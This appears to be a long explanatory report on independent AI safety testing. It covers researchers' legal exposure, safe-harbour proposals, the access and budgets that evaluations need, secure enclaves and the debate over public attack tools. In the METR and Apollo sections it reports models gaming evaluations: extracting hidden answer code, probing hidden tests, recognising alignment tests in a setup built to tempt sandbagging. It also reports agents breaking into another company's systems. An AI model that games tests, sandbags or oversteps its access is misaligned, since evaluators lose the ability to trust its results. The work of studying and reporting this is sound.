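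Neither law is a purely theoretical worry. Longpre and colleagues point out that companies have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against security researchers. Their closest example from generative AI is the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT to gather evidence, and OpenAI alleged in its motion to dismiss that the newspaper had hacked its product. Midjourney's terms at the time warned users who infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You". Both examples concern copyright, with a lot of money at stake, and they don't show that an AI company would sue an academic over a safety test, but a researcher without a lawyer may not want to rely on that difference.

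Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from Section 1201, and security researchers had already won one. A 2023 petition asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI, and supporters later argued for widening it to cover research on whether AI is trustworthy. In October 2024 the Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the recommendation.

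The Office did not object to the research, but concluded that section 1201 was not the main obstacle to it. Researchers mainly feared that companies would close their accounts, and an exemption would not stop companies from doing that. Some supporters of the petition still called the result a partial win, because the Office's reasoning implied that much ordinary red teaming, such as typing prompts that get around a refusal, does not violate section 1201. Their reading is plausible, but a court could disagree, so it offers less security than an exemption. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

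In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for "good-faith security research". The Department defined this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to promote security or safety. The policy guides prosecutors and does not stop a company from suing researchers.

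It also may not cover much of AI safety research. A chatbot that tells someone with a severe asthma attack to wait two days for an appointment has a serious fault, but it is not obviously a security flaw in the way that leaking one customer's messages to another would be. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, argued in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the Department for clearer guidance about AI.

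### What researchers are asking companies to promise

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who do good-faith research within agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer both a *legal safe harbour*, a promise not to sue these researchers, and a *technical safe harbour*, a promise not to suspend their accounts. Both would cover research into any undesirable model behaviour, including outputs that the usage policy forbids.

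The legal promise addresses each of these threats. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and would make no claim under section 1201. It would waive any conflicting terms of service, but only for the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company had listed, and would avoid disrupting the service or harming other users. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would stop, report it at once and delete her copies. Security researchers have worked under similar rules for years, so companies would not have to invent them.

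A legal safe harbour of this kind depends on what a researcher does rather than who she is, so nobody has to apply for it. If there is a dispute, the researcher has to show that she followed the rules, in court if necessary. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. That seems right, because a promise that the company can withdraw whenever it dislikes the findings gives little protection to the people who need it most.

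A company's promise not to sue researchers doesn't stop the state from prosecuting them. In some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly generate certain material, whatever the reason, which is a particular problem for people who test image or video generators. Only governments can protect researchers from prosecution, either by passing a law or by announcing, as the Justice Department did for hacking, that prosecutors won't charge them. Longpre and colleagues also wrote their proposal with American law in mind, and researchers elsewhere may face different rules.

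The technical safe harbour is more complicated, because a company has to know which accounts not to suspend. One option is for universities, public bodies or charities to vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's own credentials. The company could then trace any misuse to the institution, which would be accountable for it. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the partners of the National AI Research Resource, an American government pilot that gives researchers computing power and other help. They pointed out that the University of Michigan already acted as an intermediary for independent research on Meta's social media data.

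This would reduce the developer's power to favour friendly researchers. However, Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the developer might agree to work with only a few institutions, or leave out those most critical of it. They did not discuss the risk that a university that has to answer for misuse might become cautious and reject the riskier tests, just as a company might.

They also sketched a system in which researchers register their plans and companies review suspensions afterwards. A psychologist who plans to test how a chatbot responds to people in crisis, for example, would first file a form with her name, her university, the sensitive subjects she will raise, her timetable and the account she will use. If the company's monitoring flagged her account, staff would look up the form and check whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether the flagged prompts match her plan,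 and whether she has broken the rules on disclosure. If everything was in order, she may keep her account. If the company was still worried, it could suspend her, but it would then have to contact her institution and explain why. She could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within perhaps 30 days. A researcher who hadn't filed a form would have none of these protections.

Reid Southen might not have passed the first check, because he was working as an artist and not for a research institution. Many journalists and small firms would have the same difficulty, although Longpre and colleagues wanted the list of recognised institutions to include some non-profit research groups. Registration also gives the company advance notice of what will be tested. A developer that knew which subjects the psychologist would raise could improve its answers on them before she published, and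 leave similar faults elsewhere. An independent body could prevent this by holding the forms and showing one to the company only when the company flags an account.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies that won't share control with anyone should at least publish their criteria for access, answer every applicant by a fixed date and give reasons. Anthropic's access programme falls short of this because the company can reject an application for any reason and does not explain its decisions. OpenAI now tells users they can appeal against its enforcement of the usage policy, but without promising that anyone independent will hear the appeal.

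### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not protect criminals who merely call themselves researchers, because it covers only people who followed the rules. This argument was first made for research on social media. If an attacker sells a jailbreak or uses it to defraud someone, the company can still sue him and the state can still prosecute him.

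This is a good reply for the legal safe harbour, because a court or an investigator can look at everything that happened, including whether the person reported the flaw and what they did with it. Some attackers would still get away with abusing the protection, for example by reporting one minor jailbreak as cover and keeping a better one for themselves. But the fear that an AI company would sue them for breach of contract probably deters few criminals, so protecting honest researchers from such lawsuits would help criminals very little.

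The reply works much less well for the technical safe harbour, because the company must decide while the account is still in use. It may see only a stream of requests for dangerous information, and an honest tester's requests can look the same as an attacker's. Whether someone reports a flaw is good evidence of her intentions, but it comes later. If the company guesses wrong and the model has already explained how to make a weapon, closing the account won't take back the explanation. The researchers who announced the open letter conceded on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website that telling researchers apart from attackers is the main difficulty. They accepted that companies might need to review exemptions in advance, and believed that independent third parties could make the problem manageable.

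An attacker exempted under a technical safe harbour would gain more attempts. The safe harbour protects his account from suspension but doesn't remove the model's refusals or filters, so he would still have to get past them. In the larger of the two public competitions on AI agents, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker whose account lasted for 20 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. With 100 attempts, that rises to about 97%. Suspending accounts early would be of limited use against him, because he would often have succeeded already.

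Now suppose that the safeguards are much stronger, and only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. An attacker then has a 2% chance of succeeding within twenty attempts and a 63% chance within a thousand. Suspending him quickly greatly reduces his chance of success, and exempting him from suspension would greatly increase it. Real attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts, so the true figures would differ. But the calculation suggests that exemptions are riskiest where a company has strong safeguards against a very serious harm. The risk is much lower for most other subjects, such as getting a chatbot to insult someone, where an attacker would gain little even from unlimited attempts.

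It would therefore be odd to have one rule for all subjects. A company could promise not to suspend people who test for bias, bad medical advice or failures to help users in crisis, as long as they report what they find. For biological weapons, it could insist on checking testers first. Companies already make some distinctions of this kind. Anthropic, for example, lets people apply for adjusted safeguards for work on cybersecurity and the life sciences, and checks who they are and what they are doing. By contrast, OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing appears to treat someone who tests for weapons the same as someone who tests for stereotypes.

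Even with exemptions for the less dangerous subjects, a company would make mistakes. Longpre and colleagues admitted that their proposal needed to engage more fully with counterarguments and provide more evidence about the trade-offs. No company has tried the complete scheme and published the results, so nobody yet knows how many attackers it would let through or how many researchers would come forward. A trial limited to a few universities and a few low-risk subjects would help answer both questions at very little risk.

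### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which any of its customers can adopt. It builds on the company's earlier safe harbour for security research and on the Justice Department's policy. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the Department's definition of good faith, but where the Department refers to a security flaw or vulnerability, the statement refers to a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which would cover the chatbot that tells an asthma patient to wait.

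An organisation that adopts the statement promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and not to report the researcher for it, even if she bypassed technical protections. It exempts her "on a limited basis" from terms of service that would interfere with the research. If someone else takes legal action against her and she asks for help, the organisation will make it known that she acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed much the same promises for a legal safe harbour. HackerOne also gives examples of behaviour that may forfeit protection, such as refusing to hand over findings without payment or copying the system to build a competing product.

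HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guide for organisations that use the framework, says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should refer to common standards and best practice. The company also may not withdraw protection from work that the safe harbour already covers. This is a clear improvement on "final and sole discretion", although HackerOne names no independent person to settle disputes that best practice does not resolve.

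The statement offers weaker protection against account suspension. An exemption from the terms of service should mean that companies won't suspend researchers for breaking them, but the statement doesn't expressly promise to leave accounts open, restore them or hear appeals. It also does nothing to help automated monitoring systems recognise researchers. It is therefore mainly a legal safe harbour and leaves the problem the Copyright Office identified in 2024 largely unsolved.

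Organisations have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI, whereas its older one is on by default for every new programme. Those that adopt the AI safe harbour display a badge that researchers can see. The launch announcement named no AI developer that had adopted it. The announcement listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers have not necessarily adopted the safe harbour. The rules of the security bounty that Anthropic runs through HackerOne exclude jailbreaks and give the company the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against. CyberScoop reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes, and neither company answered its request for comment. HackerOne has a commercial interest in persuading more organisations to invite testing, but that is no reason to think the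 terms are bad for researchers.

The framework may be more immediately useful to organisations that deploy AI made by others. A hospital could adopt it now and invite outsiders to test its patient assistant. But HackerOne warns that an organisation can authorise research only on systems that it owns or controls, and that its promise does not bind anyone else. If the assistant runs on OpenAI's model, the hospital can promise not to sue a tester who gets it to give dangerous advice, but it can't make that promise for OpenAI. Testers' prompts would also reach OpenAI through the hospital's account, and OpenAI might suspend that account if the hospital invited a thousand such prompts without asking first.

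## How much access, time and money does a useful test need?

Permission to test an AI model is of little use to a researcher who can't see enough of the model, run enough trials or pay for them. How much she needs depends on what she wants to find out. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from the outside, and 960 responses were enough to show that it often underestimated severe asthma attacks. It is much harder to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show.

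### What each kind of access adds

Black-box testing, which uses only the model's answers, works well for failures that are frequent and visible. If a chatbot gives bad advice half the time in some situation, five trials have only about a 3% chance of all missing the fault. Black-box testing is also enough to compare how a model treats different languages or groups of people, or to check whether a known jailbreak still works. One successful attempt proves that a safeguard can fail, but testers can't rule out failure however many attempts they make.

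Black-box testing is much worse at finding a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, someone could tamper with a model so that it writes insecure software whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A tester who never types that phrase will see a normal model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe methods that look for such triggers using the model's *gradients*, which measure how much its output would change if an input or parameter changed slightly. Charnock and colleagues think that backdoors would remain very hard to find from outside even if the tester had all the training data.

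It is also hard to show from outside that a model can't do something. The model may have failed because it lacks the ability, because a safeguard blocked it, because the tester prompted it poorly, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Testing a version with reduced safeguards rules out the safeguard explanation, and reading the model's written reasoning can help detect sandbagging.

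Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 requests. A tester who sees only replies needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. If she can see the probability of each possible next word, she can calculate the chance of that reply directly, though only for the wording she thought to check. Grey-box access, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, also includes *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on the tester's own examples to see whether a hidden ability emerges. The developer risks outsiders using the probabilities to work out the model's size and design. The fine-tuning examples could also help an attacker if they leaked.

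With white-box access, a tester can change a model's internals and see how its behavior changes. For example, she could erase the model's representation of gender and check whether its decisions about job applicants change. This access is the most dangerous kind to grant, because someone could use it to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its parameters. It has also been tried the least. The evidence that it reveals more comes from open-weight models, and Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed model.

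Their three access levels also cover information and time:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reduced-safeguard versions, copies from different stages of training and written reasoning | The developer's standing instructions to the model, subjects left out of training, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
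| AL2 | Adds word probabilities, fine-tuning and the responses of safety filters | Adds technical settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the internals and the safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

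Even AL1 provides far more access than an ordinary customer gets. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to help define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice asks for. They think companies could offer AL2 now without much security risk. That may be right for the few evaluators who already work under agreements, but letting thousands of strangers fine-tune a model would be a much bigger step.

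### How many trials fit into a week

Outside evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. That limits what a tester can conclude, even if everything goes well.

Suppose she runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. At 100 trials a day, she can run 500 trials in five days, for an upper limit of 0.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials, or thirty days. One failure in the first 500 trials would raise the limit to about 0.95%.

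Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the harm and on how many people use the system. If a chatbot answered a million medical questions a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% could mean nearly 1,000 bad answers daily. The calculation is also valid only if the trials resemble real use. It doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who searches for the one prompt in a million that works.

Many testers can't run 100 trials a day. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on use. If four teams shared 100 trials a day, each would have 125 after five days, and its upper limit would be 2.4% instead of 0.6%. Some testers also told Axios they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thought both problems arose because companies give access voluntarily, so "you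 have to stay on their good side".

Testers need time to think as well as to run trials. With three weeks or less, evaluators can rarely design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong, according to Charnock and colleagues. Deep access doesn't make up for a lack of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Mother Jones reported that they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

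Longer tests can also delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that evaluators end up testing something different from what the public gets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, would rather have outsiders test models during training. He argues that a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before its release. Testing during training would also give evaluators more time, though they would have to repeat some of the work on the finished model.

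### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, illustrates how much a result can depend on things other than the model's answers. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with reduced safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning text. It also provided a guide to setting up its software for running agents and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

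METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its early submissions to uncover the hidden tests used to grade its work.

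When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

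METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A model that cheated on a task may or may not have been able to do it without cheating, so the first figure could be too low and the second is probably far too high. METR still concluded that the model was not much more capable at software and research than the best existing ones. METR based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A tester with the same access to the model but no information from OpenAI would have had less reason to be confident in that conclusion.

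Without the reasoning text, a careful tester could still have caught some of the cheating by reading the model's submitted code, but would have found it harder to tell how the model interpreted the test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about METR's test environment, which is a reason to doubt that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a clearer example of how reasoning text can matter. Apollo Research led an earlier model, GPT-5.5, to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, which gave it a reason to sandbag. It still got almost every question right. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or strong signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with none in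 the control samples. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 would have sandbagged if it had believed the situation was real, but it makes the high scores much weaker evidence that it wouldn't have.

Reading such records takes people as well as access. When reviewers went through METR's results for another model, GPT-5.4, and disqualified the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6. Access of this kind also can't settle every question. METR thought it a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, but worried that later models might have learned to avoid detection. To rule that out, METR said, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

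### What a large evaluation costs

AIDX's 1,200 test cases for the Singapore health assistant cost about US$221 in computing. Testing agents costs far more, because an agent may take many steps to complete each task. A Hugging Face article, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), collects some published costs. One run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine tests.

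Running each test once isn't enough to show whether an agent is reliable. On a customer service test, one agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed all eight times. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers have found ways to rank models on fixed lists of questions with a hundredth of the computing or less, but the best methods for agents cut it by only about half to two-thirds. A shortened test that ranks models correctly may still miss rare failures, which safety testers often care about most.

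A test on a small budget can also give the wrong answer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute varied how many *tokens* (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) an agent could use on each task. It estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of 14 hours with 50 million. Hugging Face lists a price of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model. At that price, before any discounts, each attempt would cost $37.50 with the smaller budget and $750 with the larger one. A university that could afford only the smaller budget might conclude that a model was much less dangerous than it was.

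Some subjects need less computing. On a health test, UK AISI found that all the models stopped improving within their usual budgets. A doctor who studies a chatbot's medical advice can therefore do good work with little money, while someone who studies hacking often can't.

Besides computing, testers can face high costs for information. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed his concern, saying its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

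*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and on time may cost millions of dollars a year. It adds that a capability quickly becomes cheaper to use once the best models have it. Poorer testers can therefore often afford a test if they wait, but by then the public may have been using the model for some time.

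### Credits and computing for researchers

Companies offer outside researchers some help with these costs. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 of credits, valid for a year, according to the funding directory Granted AI. It especially encourages early-stage researchers and those with little money to apply. Anthropic's programme gives $1,000, and sometimes more, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). A thousand dollars would pay for four tests like the one in Singapore, but only about a tenth of a PaperBench run. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, so its credits may arrive too late to test a new model in its first weeks.

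A few people get much more. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme that provides a stipend, access to models and technical support. Anthropic has a similar programme. OpenAI also announced in July 2026 that it would give 100,000 academics a year of free access to its best models, worth about $200 a month each. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) noted that the offer was for mathematicians and scientists in general, rather than people who study AI. Many AI researchers say they need the models' parameters and training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep private, partly to prevent misuse.

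Governments can provide computing power, as the United States does through its National AI Research Resource pilot. This helps most with open-weight models, because researchers can't run a closed model on a public computer unless its developer gives them a copy. Testers can also help, at lower cost, by publishing the full records of their runs in a common format, as Hugging Face suggests. A university could then build on a $9,500 test that someone else had paid for.

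### Leaks, theft and secure enclaves

Developers mainly worry that, with deeper access, evaluators might reveal trade secrets and more people would be in a position to steal or misuse a dangerous model. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that companies feared evaluators who worked inside their offices might take secrets to rivals. The companies were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators and whether to forbid evaluators to work inside two companies at once. But a person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that trade secrets and information about risk often overlap. For example, details of how a company trained its model might be useful both to a competitor and to someone looking for hidden dangers.

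The worry about unauthorised access is realistic. Anthropic had withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders gained access anyway in April 2026, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic told The Next Web that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nobody has suggested that safety evaluators were responsible, but every outside organisation with access is another possible route in. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred.

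A controlled interface is one way to reduce the risk. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the tester sends in her analysis and gets back the results. Tlaie and Farrell call the deepest version "de facto white-box" access, because the tester can run any process on the model without being able to copy its parameters. However, the results can still reveal something about the model's design, and the developer may be able to see the tester's questions. If those questions end up in a later model's training data, even by accident, they may inflate its score.

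A *secure enclave* can protect both the developer's and the tester's secrets. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and the developer and the tester each check that it matches the software they agreed to. The developer then uploads the model and the tester uploads her questions. Once both have approved the code, it runs and releases only the results they agreed on.

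Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from the AILuminate safety test, and its owners had kept them from every model. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, judged the answers. The Singapore AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, believe this was the first time anyone had kept both a leading company's model and another organisation's test secret in this way. The enclave added less than 5% to the computing required.

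The technique is not yet ready for routine use on the largest models. This test ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. Removing all of Google's private code from the software would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Google's own service also verified the fingerprint, so the tester still had to trust the model's owner to some extent. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code reviews are now a bigger obstacle than computing, which puts small testers without lawyers at a disadvantage.

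The hardware also has weaknesses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says recent designs gained speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks, so they may not withstand an attacker with access to the machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that enclaves for outside evaluation were one to four years away and warned that they might require new chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a complete system must protect the questions before they enter the enclave and the answers until they reach the right person.

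An enclave also doesn't prevent misuse by the tester. If she gets a reduced-safeguard model to explain how to make a weapon, she can still read the explanation, because encryption hides it only from other people. Enclaves and interfaces therefore protect better against theft than against misuse, and companies would still have to check who was testing the most dangerous abilities.

### A few testers with deep access, or many with shallow access

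For now, companies give deep access to very few people. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes Apollo Research's agreement to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company. Ordinary customers could not answer that question, however many of them tried, because they can't see OpenAI's training records or unreleased models. Letting in more teams would increase the risk of leaks and take more time from the OpenAI staff who have to supervise and help them.

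But six people inside a company are unlikely to find what the twenty South Korean graduates found about prejudice against regional universities. If they make a mistake, hardly anyone else can notice, because other researchers can't repeat their tests. Many people with shallow access can check one another's work, as long as the model doesn't change between tests. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that companies keep versions of their models stable and label them clearly. It also proposed an access programme run through an independent intermediary, which could give some academics deeper access without leaving the choice to the developer.

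The two groups could achieve more by working together. For example, an evaluator with access to ChatGPT Health's safety filters could investigate why the crisis banner disappeared and check whether the same fault affected other warnings. But she would have had no particular reason to look before Ramaswamy and colleagues found the problem.

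## Do public attack tools help attackers more than defenders?

Free attack tools such as garak are very useful to independent testers with little money, but criminals can download them too. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish similar tools for ordinary software, and they have gathered some data on the question.

### The objection and the reply

An attack tool automates the slow work of finding a system's weaknesses and gives an attacker the same results as a defender. Hilt and Zahravi warn in *From Defense to Offense* that such tools can raise criminals' success rates, save them time and money, and let them attack a system before its owner has fixed it. Some criminals use a public tool as it is, while others build on it and disguise it. Even government-backed hackers with advanced tools of their own use public ones. The group APT41, for example, has used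 a public red-teaming tool.

Many people would like to rob a bank's customers but don't know how to break into its computers. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX*, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said AI-powered hacking tools had removed this barrier: "now you only need the intent to be successful". If he is right, public tools let unskilled people carry out attacks, as well as helping existing attackers. Defenders also have the harder job, because they must fix every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one they missed.

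Supporters of public tools reply that capable attackers already have their own, so keeping tools secret mainly deprives everyone else. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes a criminal group with its own *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a popular administration program. The group had probably written it with AI's help. Google worked with the program's maker to disclose the flaw before the group could carry out its planned mass attack.

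Supporters also point out that people can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. A small hospital can't afford to write its own testing software, so without a free tool it may learn about its chatbot's weaknesses only when someone exploits them.

The reply is convincing for skilled attackers but does little to address the worry about unskilled ones. A tool that barely helps a foreign intelligence service could help an unskilled teenager a lot. Whether publishing it does more good than harm depends on how many unskilled attackers use it and whether defenders fix the flaws it finds.

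### SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networked computers for weaknesses. The operator chose targets by filling in a form, and SATAN displayed a tutorial about each weakness it found. This ease of use would help an inexperienced intruder as much as an inexperienced administrator, and the program drew threats from the US Department of Justice. Companies now routinely scan their own networks, so Farmer and Venema have largely won the argument for releasing such tools, at least for scanners.

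Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a free collection of working exploits. Testers value it because a company may ignore a theoretical weakness until somebody demonstrates it. But it also helps intruders more than a scanner does, because it lets them exploit a flaw as well as find it.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for *penetration testing*, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to test its defences. Criminals have used it so widely that Microsoft and the tool's owner, Fortra, announced a campaign against them in March 2025. According to ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor*, the campaign cut daily malicious use by 80%. This suggests that the owner of a commercial tool can reduce misuse even after criminals have obtained it. But total attacks may not have fallen by as much, since criminals could have switched to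 another tool.

These histories show that both sides use public tools, which nobody disputes. They don't reveal how many attacks would have happened anyway.

### What happens after someone publishes exploit code

Researchers have come closer to an answer by studying individual exploits. Publishing an exploit should have effects similar to publishing a tool, because tools like Metasploit consist largely of exploits.

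Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* examined about 94,600 publicly recorded software flaws. Exploit code existed for 23% of them, but there was evidence of real attacks on only 2%. Attacks were seven times as likely on flaws with exploit code, and detections rose fivefold once the code came out. The sevenfold difference is weak evidence that the code causes attacks, because researchers and criminals both prefer flaws in widely used software. The fivefold rise is better evidence because it followed the code's release.

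The seventh volume of Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* studied the timing of attacks, using records from nearly 500 organisations and flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the *patch* (the software maker's fix), attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over six times as many organisations.

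According to SC Media's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows*, people who favour early publication believe that it helps penetration testers and encourages patching. Cyentia Institute found no sign that it speeds up patching. Organisations took about 63 days on average to fix a flaw if the exploit came first, and 53 days if the patch did. However, these figures measure how quickly customers fixed the flaw. The main reason for publishing early is to press the software maker to write a patch quickly, and the figures don't show whether that works.

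Public code might also appear to increase attacks because it helps security firms recognise ones that were already happening, as Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* noted when reporting on an earlier study in the series. Cyentia Institute checked this in its seventh volume. Less than 0.2% of all the attack activity it recorded fell on the first day that security products could recognise the attack, so there was no large backlog of hidden attacks.

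Cyentia claimed to have ruled out every explanation except that early exploit code helps attackers, but it tested only three. People who publish exploits early may choose flaws that are unusually easy or tempting to attack, in which case some of the 98 days would not be due to publication. Kenna Security, which sells software for managing such flaws, paid for the study. The study's figures probably exaggerate the effect of publication, though the true effect is unlikely to be zero.

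Ransbotham and Mitra, writing for LSE Business Review, reached a more balanced conclusion. They used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms to compare telling everyone about a flaw immediately with telling the software maker or security companies first. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread more widely, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra inferred that defenders had also reacted faster, since attackers give up on a flaw when they can no longer exploit it.

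That seems to conflict with Cyentia's finding that early exploits didn't speed up fixes, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. A description of a flaw is often enough for a defender to block attacks on it or switch off the affected feature. Working exploit code adds much less for the defender, but it adds a great deal for an attacker who couldn't have written it.

Even fixing a flaw can help attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that flaws with a patch attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or public ones without a patch. Skilled attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong, then attack customers who haven't installed it.

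Such studies will also make publishing exploit code look much more dangerous than it is if they count the code itself as an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a data set in which entries from a public library of exploit code had been counted as attacks. These entries made up 40% of the evidence of exploitation. After the correction, the number of flaws that attackers had apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

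The newest evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these organisations with 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have access. The Glasswing organisations' disclosures rose by two-thirds or more, and the amount of public exploit code for their flaws rose about as much. But attackers didn't exploit more flaws. Both before and after the launch, they exploited about 6.5 of the flaws these organisations disclosed each month within three months of disclosure.

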